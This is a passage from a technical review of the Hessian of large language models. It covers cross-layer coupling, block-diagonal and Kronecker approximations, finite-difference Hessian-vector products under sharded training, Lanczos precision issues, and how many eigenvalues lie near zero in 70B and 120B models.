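Dong and colleagues make the most careful case for a nearly block-diagonal Hessian. Each of their blocks covers the incoming weights of one neuron, so it is much smaller than a layer. They prove that, at random initialization, the off-diagonal blocks within a layer become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. The proof covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, under both squared and cross-entropy loss.

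In the output layer, the coupling between the rows of two different tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $-p_i p_j$, while the curvature of row $i$ is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$. If all $V$ tokens are equally likely, each coupling is $1/(V-1)$ the size of a row's curvature, or about 1/32,000 for Llama 2's vocabulary. But each row has $V-1$ such couplings, and they sum to exactly the opposite of the diagonal term, because raising all logits equally changes no prediction. In this case, a block-diagonal approximation that ignores the couplings is accurate for a random direction, but it gives the direction that raises all logits equally about the same curvature as the others, when its true curvature is zero.

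In the hidden layer, the coupling between two neurons depends on the dot product of their outgoing weights. The diagonal term is a sum of $V$ squares, while the cross-term is a sum of $V$ products with random signs, which mostly cancel to leave a total of order $\sqrt{V}$. The ratio of the cross-term to the diagonal term therefore falls only as $1/\sqrt{V}$.

A transformer's MLP neurons write into vectors of, say, 1,024 numbers rather than directly into the logits, and the unembedding matrix later expands these vectors to the whole vocabulary. With random weights, the relevant dot products have about 1,024 independent terms, so the ratio of a cross-term to the diagonal term is closer to $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 3%, however large the vocabulary is. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the squared cross-terms would add up to the same order as the squared diagonal term. The theorem does not cover this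 architecture, so a large vocabulary alone does not guarantee near-independence inside a language model.

An explanation from 2004 attributed the Hessian's small cross-blocks to cross-entropy loss, whose factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the model grows confident. Dong and colleagues point out that in binary classification this factor multiplies the diagonal blocks and the cross-blocks alike. They did find that training affects the coupling between layers. In a small network trained with cross-entropy, the block between the two layers began with a striped pattern that faded during training. Zhang reports that in deeper networks the blocks between distant layers are dense at initialization.

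*How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026) covers three language models of about one billion parameters with random weights. In one attention head of each, the dominance of the diagonal within the query, key, value and output matrices grew with the model's width. This result again concerns weights within a single matrix, before training.

### How weak entries add up

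*Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (Ilin, 2025) reports exact pieces of the Hessian of OPT-125M, a trained language model. One piece covered 768 weights from the first layer's query matrix. Others covered up to 1,800 weights, drawn from the matrices of one layer, from the query matrices of all 12 layers, or from all 72 linear layers at 25 weights each. Ilin describes the result as approximately diagonal. Ilin differentiated perplexity instead of the loss, which makes little difference where the gradient is small.

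A small sample of the matrix can look diagonal even if the full matrix is not. The linear layers of this model have about 85 million weights. Suppose every off-diagonal entry is a thousandth of the diagonal one. In a sample of 1,800 weights, the squares of a row's off-diagonal entries add up to 0.2% of the squared diagonal entry, and a heatmap shows a clean diagonal line. Over the full row, they add up to 85 times the squared diagonal entry.

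*CommuteProp* (2026) reports that in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the median cross-block entry was 7% of the median within-block entry, and the ratio at the 99th percentile was 5%. If the ratio were 7% throughout, the squared entries in a layer's cross-blocks with 27 other layers of the same size would sum to only 13% of the total for its own block. But the largest entries contribute most to a sum of squares, and the largest cross-block entry was about half the largest within-block one. If that ratio held throughout, the cross-block sum would be about seven times the within-block sum. We can't tell which case is closer from percentiles of single entries, but a matrix-vector product can help because it combines all the entries.

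### Comparing whole and masked probes

Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal assumption with such products. They drew a random vector $v$ over all parameters and computed $Hv$. For each transformer layer $b$, they then set $v$ to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. Within the layer, the masked product is $H_{bb}v_b$, while the whole product also contains the cross-terms:

$$(Hv)_b = H_{bb} v_b + \sum_{c \neq b} H_{bc} v_c .$$

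If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two would be equal, with a relative error of zero and a cosine similarity of one.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity | Error expected from the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B, general text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek coder 1.3B, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The last column is a consistency check. The entries of $v$ in different layers are independent, so with millions of dimensions the two terms on the right are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared cosine is then roughly the diagonal block's share of the squared norm of its whole row of blocks. The relative error should therefore be close to $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2}$ and not much above 1.

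The Qwen figures pass this check. The squared cosine gives the diagonal block a share of about 10%. If the other 27 layers split the remaining 90% equally, each cross-block would have 3.3%, so the diagonal block would be larger than any single cross-block but much smaller than all of them combined.

The coding model's error of 1.21 is too large for coupling alone to explain. With a cosine near zero, it implies that the masked product was about 0.69 times as long as the whole product and nearly perpendicular to it. Independent noise in the two products would produce this, and pure noise would give an error of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If both products were equally noisy and the diagonal block contributed almost nothing, noise would make up about half the squared length of the whole product.

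Noise may have affected the coding model's result. Its products were more than twenty times smaller than Qwen's, and Granziol and Juarev computed them from differences between nearby gradients, which can be smaller than the rounding errors. They also kept the model in training mode, where any dropout would switch off different random units in each calculation. The last layer had a much higher cosine than the others. They attribute this to fewer later layers mixing its output, but the signal there may also have been stronger relative to the noise. The Qwen result is good evidence of strong coupling between layers, but the coding model's result shows little about how strong the coupling is.

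### The Hessian may be more coupled than the Fisher matrix

The masked-probe test used the Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix. The difference between them, the remainder, may lie largely in the cross-blocks. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, explain that in networks with ReLU activations, the remainder is zero within each layer and can be nonzero only between layers. The two-weight network $f = ab$ shows this in miniature. At $a = b = 1$ with target 0,

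$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) reports that in attention, the mixed derivative between queries and keys has a term that comes from multiplying them together and can be nonzero even where the softmax contributes nothing. Attention heads are also coupled, even though they are computed separately, because they share inputs, an output projection and a loss.

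Measurements on image models suggest that the remainder matters in practice. *Layers Matter* (2026) measures the coupling between two blocks by dividing the largest singular value of their cross-block by the geometric mean of the two diagonal blocks' largest eigenvalues. For neighbouring blocks, this ratio averaged 1.25 in ResNet-50 and 0.81 in the transformer ViT-B/16. For blocks further apart, it was higher, at 1.80 and 0.98. The ratio cannot exceed 1 in a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so if the estimates for ResNet-50 are accurate, some of its coupling must come from the remainder, which Fisher-based methods leave out.

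The Gauss-Newton matrix also has cross-blocks, equal to the average of $J_b^\top S J_c$, which are large when two layers change the predictions in similar ways. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much these blocks matter for training a 150-million-parameter LLaMA model. At each step, their method approximately minimised a quadratic approximation of the loss, built from the whole Gauss-Newton matrix. It reached the target loss in 54 steps. A version that treated every layer separately took 78 steps, and SOAP, the best existing optimizer they tried, took 292.

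Dropping the cross-layer terms lost only a small part of the gain, but this does not show that $G$ is nearly block-diagonal, because an optimizer can work with a poor estimate of the matrix if the combined step still points in a useful direction. For example, if the loss is $(a+b-1)^2$ and both parameters start at 0, minimizing over each one separately would move it to 1. If both move, their sum is 2 and the error is as large as before. Halving the step brings the loss to zero, even though the two parameters are as strongly coupled as they can be. Abreu and colleagues chose the length of every step with a line search, and the layerwise version needed smaller step lengths to choose from to converge stably.

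Hong and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy more directly, using MLPs small enough to compute the full Hessian, which classified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. They went from the Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time. Dropping the cross-layer blocks accounted for 7% to 22% of the total error, and its share grew from 7% to 13% as the network went from one hidden layer to eight. Replacing EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's was usually the largest source of error, at 35% to 70%.

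In the eight-layer network after 1,000 epochs of training, the cross-layer step accounted for only 8% of the error but 47% of the decline in the quality of influence estimates. Transformers are far deeper than the networks in this study and also use attention, so these percentages may not apply to them.

### A sum of Kronecker products across layers

Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, tried to keep the cross-layer terms without storing the whole matrix. They put the gradients of one or more transformer layers into a single vector and reshape it into a roughly square matrix, ignoring the boundaries between weight matrices. The empirical Fisher is then exactly a sum

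$$\tilde F = \sum_i \sigma_i\, U_i \otimes V_i ,$$

and the method keeps the $r$ largest terms. It finds them by repeated multiplication with the reshaped gradients, then replaces the diagonal with its exact value. For a fixed $r$, memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The team checked the method on a two-layer perceptron with 8,000 parameters, where the true Hessian is available. The approximation explained 42.3% of the Hessian's squared norm with 16 terms, a relative error of 0.76, and 17.8% with one term. The team still considers one term enough to reveal the structure of a language model, and used one for its timing runs. Those runs also used only 20 batches, so the empirical Fisher had at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues before the diagonal correction. The method may show which layers interact, but is not suited to estimating a spectrum.

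For language models, Yusupov and colleagues relied on compression experiments with OPT-350M, Qwen2-0.5B, OLMo2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compressed one type of matrix at a time in all but the first and last three layers, either rounding the weights to 4 bits or setting half of them to zero. Per parameter, the value projections caused the largest rise in perplexity in every case except the 4-bit OLMo2 model, where the down-projection caused a larger rise. The Fisher estimates were also highest for the value projections. This ranking fits the earlier finding that value projections have more curvature per parameter than queries, keys or MLPs.

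Without the division by parameter count, the picture changes. The team also set 90% of the weights to zero and measured the fall in average accuracy on five tests:

| Model | Most damaging type of matrix | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall for value projections (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | MLP up-projection | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Value projection | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | MLP up-projection | 16.2 | 5.3 |
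| Qwen2.5-7B | MLP gate projection | 34.1 | 3.2 |

The value projections in the Qwen models are very small, so dividing their effect by their size magnifies it. They may be the most fragile matrices per weight removed, but in three of the four models they are far from the most damaging to compress as a whole.

To test for coupling, the team compressed pairs of matrix types and subtracted the two separate rises in perplexity from the joint rise. For a quadratic loss at a minimum, the same subtraction applied to the loss gives exactly the cross-term $\delta_b^\top H_{bc}\,\delta_c$. Among pairs of an attention and an MLP matrix, this difference was largest for those that included the value projection, in line with the earlier Fisher estimates.

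However, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the joint rise can exceed the sum of the separate rises without any coupling. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20, and compressing either of two matrices raises it to 30. If the increases in loss simply add, compressing both multiplies the perplexity by 1.5 twice and gives 45. The joint rise is 25, while the separate rises sum to 20. This effect is largest for pairs of matrices that each do the most damage when compressed alone. Repeating the subtraction with the loss would remove it.

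In another experiment, the team compressed all the MLP matrices and then fine-tuned one type of attention matrix to repair the damage. Tuning the value projections recovered the most performance, while tuning queries or keys helped little. Coupling would explain this, but the value projections also affect the output more per parameter, which would make tuning them more effective whatever caused the damage.

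The attention output projection was an exception. Its estimated curvature was low, but compressing it together with the MLP up-projection raised perplexity notably. Yusupov and colleagues suspect that rounding disturbs a few unusually large coordinates that later MLPs depend on. If so, the change would be too large for any second-order approximation to predict, even one with cross-layer terms.

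## What limits these measurements in models with billions of parameters?

Testing whether layers interact takes a few dozen Hessian-vector products, but measuring the spectrum far into its tail takes a thousand or more. In a model with billions of parameters, even one product is difficult to compute because the software used to train such models does not support the usual method. Kalra and colleagues note that most studies of the largest Hessian eigenvalue have used models with about 10 million parameters.

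### Why sharded training blocks the second backward pass

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 280 GB at four bytes per parameter, twice the memory of a large GPU. Engineers therefore train such models with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores only a shard of the parameters. The GPUs collect the full parameters from one another just before the forward and backward passes (PyTorch, *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard*, 2024).

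Backpropagating twice requires an unbroken record of the first backward pass, including the step where the GPUs add up their gradients. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, explains that FSDP adds up the gradients outside the recorded calculation and then clears them, which breaks the record the second pass needs. PyTorch's *FullyShardedDataParallel* (2022) lists double backward passes as unsupported. The second pass also doubles the memory needed for intermediate results.

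Attention causes a separate problem because fast implementations such as FlashAttention, which avoid storing the full table of attention weights, typically lack the second derivatives needed for Hessian-vector products. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) therefore used a plain implementation for these products, as did Granziol. The plain version stores one weight for every pair of positions in every head, or about a million per head for a 1,024-token sequence, so memory use grows with the square of the sequence length.

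HessFormer avoids sharding by placing whole layers on different GPUs of a single server. This keeps the record intact and allows double backpropagation, but the layers run one after another, so seven of eight GPUs are idle at any moment. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training losses differed from single-GPU losses only on the order of $10^{-6}$, and the estimated spectra were nearly identical.

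Granziol and Juarev keep the sharding and give up the second backward pass. They estimate the product from two ordinary gradients $g$, a small distance apart:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \varepsilon v) - g(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Each GPU shifts its own shard of the parameters by $\varepsilon v$, the GPUs compute a gradient as usual, and they repeat both steps with a shift of $-\varepsilon v$. Beyond the normal traffic of two gradient computations, the GPUs exchange only single numbers, such as dot products. On a 32-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs, a Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for HessFormer. The batches were also larger, with 80 sequences compared with HessFormer's 32, so if each time covers one batch, the method was about ten times faster per sequence.

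Kalra and colleagues avoid gradients of gradients in another way. They increase the learning rate along the current update direction until the loss rises, which takes five or six forward passes. If this happens at a rate $\eta_c$, they call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it equals

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2},$$

where $c_i$ is the gradient's component along eigenvector $i$. With this measure they followed the curvature of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through training, where it fell rapidly at first and then kept rising. The measure is a single weighted average, though, so it cannot show how many eigenvalues are small.

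### How large should the finite-difference step be?

The step $\varepsilon$ must be neither too large nor too small. Expanding the two gradients around $\theta$ gives

$$g(\theta \pm \varepsilon v) = g \pm \varepsilon Hv + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, a \pm \tfrac{\varepsilon^3}{6}\, c + \ldots,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the second and third derivatives of the gradient along $v$. Subtracting cancels $g$ and $a$. Dividing by $2\varepsilon$ then leaves $Hv + \varepsilon^2 c/6$, so the truncation error grows with the square of the step.

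Rounding has the opposite effect. If the computer stores numbers with a relative error of $u$, each gradient is off by about $u\lVert g \rVert$, and dividing by a small step magnifies this error. The total is roughly

$$E(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\lVert c \rVert + \frac{u \lVert g \rVert}{\varepsilon}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step,

$$\varepsilon^\star = \left(\frac{3u\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert}\right)^{1/3},$$

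at which the error is proportional to $u^{2/3}$. Arithmetic that is a thousand times more precise therefore allows a step ten times smaller and reduces the error a hundredfold.

For float32, Granziol and Juarev take $u \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and predict a best step between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, with errors around $10^{-5}$. For bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant digits, they predict a best step near 0.1 and errors around 1%. These values assume $\lVert g \rVert$ and $\lVert c \rVert$ are of similar size.

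On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared only for steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The predicted range and the range that worked overlap only at $10^{-3}$. Because of the cube root, if the best step were ten times smaller than predicted, $\lVert g \rVert$ would be about a thousandth of $\lVert c \rVert$. That is plausible in a trained model, where the gradient is small but the higher derivatives need not be small, but Granziol and Juarev did not measure $\lVert c \rVert$. In practice, one has to find the step by trial.

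The formula also omits the rounding of the parameters themselves. The vector $v$ has length one, so in a model with $n$ parameters its typical entry is $1/\sqrt{n}$. In Pythia-160M, a step of $10^{-5}$ should move a typical weight by $8 \times 10^{-10}$. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighbouring float32 numbers are $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so most weights of that size would round back to their old values. With a step of $10^{-4}$, they would move by about four spacings. This rounding may be why the smaller step failed.

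The same calculation casts doubt on the largest run so far, in which Granziol and Juarev used a step of $10^{-4}$ for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. A step of that size along a random unit vector would move a typical weight by $3 \times 10^{-10}$. This is less than a sixth of the float32 spacing near 0.02, so rounding would leave nearly all weights of that size unchanged. To move each weight as far as in Pythia-160M, the step would have to be about 27 times larger. If the weights were in bfloat16, the problem would be far worse. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious signs of low precision in the result, but they report only one step size for this model, and a wrong step size on Pythia-160M still gave a smooth-looking spectrum.

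A larger step changes the quantity being measured as well as its error, because the difference quotient equals $Hv$ averaged over the segment from $\theta - \varepsilon v$ to $\theta + \varepsilon v$. For example, the curvature of the one-parameter loss $\tfrac12 x^2 + 10^{-6}\sin(10^4 x)$ varies between −99 and 101, although the sine term never changes the loss by more than a millionth. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate stays between 0.9 and 1.1. Granziol and Juarev prove a similar averaging formula for second differences of the loss. For questions about training or compression, the average may be more useful than the second derivative at the point.

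### Lost orthogonality and ghost eigenvalues

Even when the products with $H$ are accurate, a Lanczos run eventually goes wrong unless it stores all its vectors. The vectors should be perpendicular to one another, so once Lanczos has found the largest eigenvalue, later vectors should have no component along its eigenvector. Rounding leaves a tiny component there, and multiplying by $H$ stretches it more than any other component.

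Suppose the largest eigenvalue is three times as far from zero as any other. The unwanted component then grows by a factor of about $3 + \sqrt{8} \approx 5.8$ per step. It starts at $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the relative rounding error of float32, and reaches order one in about ten steps. Lanczos then finds the same eigenvalue a second time, and this duplicate is called a ghost eigenvalue. Double precision would delay the ghost by only about 11 more steps, because the growth is exponential.

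Granziol ran 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without stored vectors. The run without them already had several ghosts next to the largest eigenvalues, though the range of the spectrum and the shape of its bulk were preserved. He therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps, and often uses ten for very large models. He also quotes Christopher Paige's 1976 estimate that the vectors deviate from orthogonality by about $ku$ after $k$ steps. At 25 steps this is $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, far too little to produce duplicates, so the estimate can only apply before the first eigenvalues converge.

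Ritz weights can expose some ghosts. With a random start, a single eigenvalue of a 1.5-billion-parameter model should have a weight of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Granziol found one outlier with a weight of $10^{-27}$. A real eigenvalue would have a weight that small in only about one in a billion runs. Ghosts with larger weights are harder to recognise, and they make any count of outliers too high.

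Meterez and colleagues found that the recurrence quickly lost accuracy around depth 100, whatever the precision. This is later than Granziol's limit, but the criteria differ. A few duplicates waste steps and clutter the top of the spectrum long before they make the whole curve inaccurate. If the same holds in larger models, a run on a 70-billion-parameter model could go well beyond ten steps without storing its vectors. Going from ten steps to 50 would improve the resolution 25-fold for five times the computation, but it would produce some duplicates.

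### The memory needed for depth

The reliable remedy is to store every Lanczos vector and, at each step, subtract from the new vector its components along all the earlier ones. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on a 168-million-parameter model. Storing the vectors took about 750 GB, which they spread over 16 H100 GPUs.

The basis grows in proportion to both the depth and the number of parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model in float32:

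| Depth | Size of the basis | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 TB | 35 |
| 100 | 28 TB | 350 |
| 1,200 | 336 TB | 4,200 |

The GPUs would also have to hold the model, its gradients and the intermediate results of each pass. Granziol's server had eight GPUs with 140 GB each, so four vectors would have filled their memory. For the same reason, Granziol and Juarev had to drop reorthogonalization for the 120-billion-parameter model and keep only the few vectors that the recurrence needs.

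They suggest moving part of the basis to ordinary memory or disk in future. Disks are large enough but slow. Step $j$ has to read $j$ earlier vectors, so a run of 1,200 steps reads about 720,000 vectors of 280 GB each. At 12.4 GB per second, the speed of the disks in Granziol's server, that would take about six months, or twice as long with the two passes of reorthogonalization that Meterez and colleagues used. Many servers could share the work, but that again requires a large cluster.

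### How long one product takes

Computing time is the smaller obstacle, at least with sharding. In Granziol and Juarev's tests, the rest of the Lanczos algorithm added less than 2% to the time spent on matrix-vector products. For a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, one product over 160 sequences of 1,024 tokens took 12.4 seconds on one GPU and 2.2 seconds on eight. For the 32-billion-parameter version, one product over 64 such sequences took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs.

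At that speed, a product over 10 million tokens would take about 24 minutes, and 1,200 products would take about 20 days. A single server could do this for a 32-billion-parameter model if it could store the 154 TB basis. HessFormer is much slower. Granziol allows three hours on eight GPUs for each product, so 1,200 products would take five months.

### Can 16-bit numbers replace 32-bit ones?

Storing the basis in a 16-bit format would halve its size, but the two studies that tried this got conflicting results. Granziol and Juarev stored the vectors for Pythia-160M in bfloat16 and then in float32, with the dot products and the small matrix in float32 in both cases. The spectra were almost the same, apart from slightly broader outliers at the largest workable step, so they concluded that bfloat16 is sufficient. Meterez and colleagues found that float16 reduced accuracy at depth 1,200, while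 double precision did not improve on float32. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16, with 11 significant bits against 8, so the choice of format cannot explain the conflict.

Depth probably can. Finzi and colleagues estimate the effect of low precision by giving every entry of the Hessian a small independent relative error $u$. This adds a band of noise around zero with a width of order

$$u\,\sqrt{\text{mean of } \lambda^2},$$

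and no eigenvalue inside the band means anything. As a rough guide, take a matrix with 168 million eigenvalues of which 8,192 equal $\lambda_1$ and the rest are negligible. The root-mean-square eigenvalue is then $0.007\,\lambda_1$. The band reaches up to about $\lambda_1/37{,}000$ in bfloat16, $\lambda_1/290{,}000$ in float16 and $\lambda_1/2{,}400{,}000{,}000$ in float32.

A run of 20 steps resolves eigenvalues down to only $\lambda_1/400$, so it could not detect noise at any of these levels. With 1,200 steps the limit is $\lambda_1/1{,}400{,}000$, and both 16-bit formats would hide part of the tail that the run could otherwise resolve. Rounding the stored vectors differs from rounding the Hessian, so the numbers could be well off, but the pattern fits both results. Granziol and Juarev do not say how many steps their Pythia runs used, and they compared the spectra by plotting them together,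 which mainly tests the outliers. Their result supports 16-bit storage for finding large eigenvalues, but the evidence favours float32 for counting small ones.

### Which text, and how much of it?

To save memory and time, researchers also shorten the sequences and use less text. The 120-billion-parameter run used sequences of 64 tokens from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the model predicted each token from at most 63 others. The Pythia runs used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and Meterez and colleagues used 1,024. With so little context, predictions are worse, and attention heads that rely on distant tokens have none available. The measured Hessian is therefore that of a different loss from the one that training reduced, and larger output errors could make its remainder larger.

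Using too few sequences inflates the extreme eigenvalues. The Hessian of a sample is the full Hessian plus sampling noise. In the simplest random-matrix model, which earlier studies used for image classifiers, the noise on its own has eigenvalues spread between $-2\sigma$ and $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. A true outlier $\lambda$ larger than $\sigma$ then appears at

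$$\lambda + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda},$$

while one smaller than $\sigma$ disappears into the noise. With $\sigma = 5$, a true eigenvalue of 10 shows up at 12.5, and one of 4 is invisible. With four times as much text, $\sigma$ falls to 2.5. The first now appears at 10.6, and the second emerges at 5.6, just outside the noise band.

The measured spectrum depends on the size of the data sample. Finzi and colleagues measured Pythia-70M on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training data, the Pile. The largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both increased as the sample shrank. Granziol found more outliers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the sample of news text grew.

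Beyond a certain sample size, more text makes little difference to the measured spectrum. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample for Pythia-160M from about 1,000 passages (at most 2 million tokens) to 30,000 and saw no meaningful change. Meterez and colleagues compared 10 and 100 million tokens and also found little change, including in the tail of the spectrum, though only for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix.

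It is unclear whether a few million tokens are also enough for much larger models. In the random-matrix model, $\sigma$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n/N}$ for $n$ parameters and $N$ tokens if the noise in each entry stays the same. Keeping $\sigma$ constant would then require about 440 times as much text for a 70-billion-parameter model as for Pythia-160M. The noise per entry may well shrink as models grow, which would lower this figure. Granziol and Juarev suggest that larger models have more stable spectra, but they base this on Pythia-1.4B's spectrum changing little between step sizes of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, which doesn't show how much text is needed.

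The measured spectrum also depends on the kind of text sampled. In Pythia-12B, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used more of the Pile, as expected if they came from sampling noise. On Wikipedia text, a larger sample made all eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. Granziol describes the Wikipedia text as text the model had not been trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the cause may instead be that the sample contained only one kind of writing. When developers do not disclose a model's training data, outside researchers cannot draw a sample that matches it.

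### The conditions of the main measurements

The table applies the resolution rule $\lambda_1/m^2$ to each run. The last column halves the depth $m$, as Meterez and colleagues suggest for a Hessian with large eigenvalues of both signs. Both columns assume exact matrix-vector products, so finite-difference errors, ghost eigenvalues and small samples can only make the true limits worse.

| Model and study | Depth $m$ | Text | Precision and storage | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue | With half the depth |
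|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168M, Meterez and colleagues | 1,200 | 10 million tokens | float32, all vectors stored | $\lambda_1/1{,}440{,}000$ | $\lambda_1/360{,}000$ |
| Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev | not given | about 1,000 to 30,000 passages | float32 or bfloat16, all vectors stored | unknown | unknown |
| Qwen 1.5B, Granziol | 25 | part of a WikiText collection | float32, with and without stored vectors | $\lambda_1/625$ | $\lambda_1/156$ |
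| Pythia-12B, Granziol | 20 | parts of the Pile and Wikipedia | float32, vectors not stored | $\lambda_1/400$ | $\lambda_1/100$ |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B, Granziol | 10 | up to 25% of WikiText-2, or about half a million words | float32, vectors not stored | $\lambda_1/100$ | $\lambda_1/25$ |
| OpenAI 120B, Granziol and Juarev | 10 | WikiText-2 in 64-token sequences, total not given | not given, vectors not stored | $\lambda_1/100$ | $\lambda_1/25$ |

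## How many eigenvalues are close to zero in the largest models measured?

In the largest language models, short Lanczos runs put nearly every eigenvalue into a single group next to zero. The most detailed figures come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Granziol ran ten Lanczos steps on this model with a quarter of a WikiText collection, and ten more with 1% of a collection of news articles. He also ran 20 steps on Pythia-12B, using samples of the Pile and of Wikipedia. Granziol and Juarev later ran ten steps on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model. For the 12B and 120B models there are only plots, but for the 70B model Granziol printed every Ritz value and weight. Multiplying the weights by 70 billion gives the number of eigenvalues that each Ritz value stands for:

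| Ritz value, WikiText | Eigenvalues | Ritz value, news | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 1.6 | −72,160 | 0.01 |
| −81,375 | 0.8 | −71,472 | 0.0001 |
| −50,411 | 0.3 | about −29,400 | 0.0000002 |
| −36,873 | 3.4 | −11,272 | 0.02 |
| −22,339 | 2.2 | −3,630 | 3.5 |
| −7,015 | 13.7 | 0.0000011 | 70 billion |
| 0.0145 | 70 billion | 1,864 | 21.3 |
| 4,249 | 25.9 | 8,698 | 0.9 |
| 11,932 | 1.4 | 18,385 | 0.2 |
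| 21,408 | 0.6 | 23,686 | 0.1 |

On WikiText, the nine Ritz values away from zero have a total weight of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, which corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. On news text, the total weight corresponds to 26 eigenvalues. Granziol describes the steep directions as one ten-billionth of all directions, which would be only seven.

The small counts are rough because each run used a single random starting vector. The resulting errors average out over the 70 billion eigenvalues near zero, but not for a single outlier. A real eigenvalue gets a hundredth or less of its average weight in about 8% of runs, so the value at −72,160 may well be real. The value near −29,400 has a weight that a real eigenvalue would get in about one run in 3,000, so it is probably a ghost.

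Partial sums of the weights give upper and lower limits on eigenvalue counts, as Meterez and colleagues explain for Lanczos in general. On WikiText, between 10 and 50 eigenvalues lie outside the range from −7,015 to 4,249. The rest lie inside it, where the run has only one Ritz value to represent them.

### What the group near zero could contain

By the resolution rule, if the largest eigenvalue is about 82,000 in magnitude, ten steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 820. If there are large eigenvalues of both signs, the limit is closer to 3,300. Eigenvalues of 500, 5 and 0 would therefore end up in the same group.

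The Ritz values and weights do limit how many eigenvalues of a given size the group can contain. Let $P$ be any polynomial of degree at most 9 with $P(x) = 1$. If a share $s$ of the spectrum sits at $x$, the average of $P^2$ over the whole spectrum is at least $s$. Ten Lanczos steps determine this average exactly, as $\sum_i \omega_i P(\vartheta_i)^2$. Choosing the $P$ that makes it smallest gives

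$$s \le \left[\sum_i \frac{\ell_i(x)^2}{\omega_i}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the polynomial of degree 9 that equals 1 at $\vartheta_i$ and 0 at the other Ritz values.

The table shows this limit for the WikiText run and, for comparison, a hypothetical spectrum with $\lambda_i = 82{,}222 / i^{0.96}$, which extends the power law from the tail of the 168-million-parameter model's spectrum to all 70 billion eigenvalues.

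| Size of eigenvalue | Number in the power law | Largest number compatible with the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4,249 or more | 22 | 28 |
| 1,000 or more | 99 | about 600 |
| 100 or more | 1,100 | about 60,000 |
| 10 or more | 12,000 | about 6 million |
| 1 or more | 130,000 | about 600 million |

The power law stays within every limit with no zero eigenvalues, since its smallest is about 0.000003. So would a matrix with 50 large eigenvalues and 70 billion exact zeros. The run therefore shows that very few directions are very steep, but it can't show that the others are exactly flat or that the Hessian has low rank.

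It does support a weaker claim about flatness, that at least 98% of all eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, making them more than 80,000 times smaller in magnitude than the largest. This follows because the limits for negative eigenvalues are about the same as for positive ones. It assumes that the Hessian-vector products were accurate and that lost orthogonality did not distort the weights much.

The position of the group does not show whether its eigenvalues are small or exactly zero, because the numerical error is too large. The Ritz values are the eigenvalues of a small matrix whose entries have values in the tens of thousands, and a standard routine computes all of them with an absolute error of roughly machine epsilon times the largest. Float32's machine epsilon is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so for a largest value of 82,222 the error is about 0.01. Granziol asks whether a Ritz value of $10^{-6}$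 counts as zero and compares it with machine epsilon, which is about ten times smaller. But machine epsilon is a relative error, and $10^{-6}$ is well below the absolute error of 0.01.

The printed Ritz values all match float32 numbers, which suggests that the code diagonalised the small matrix in float32. If so, both 0.0145 and 0.0000011 are zero to within rounding error. If the values were accurate, the 70 billion eigenvalues near zero would add up to a billion on WikiText but only 79,000 on news text. Granziol expected that another random vector on WikiText would give a value closer to 0.0000011.

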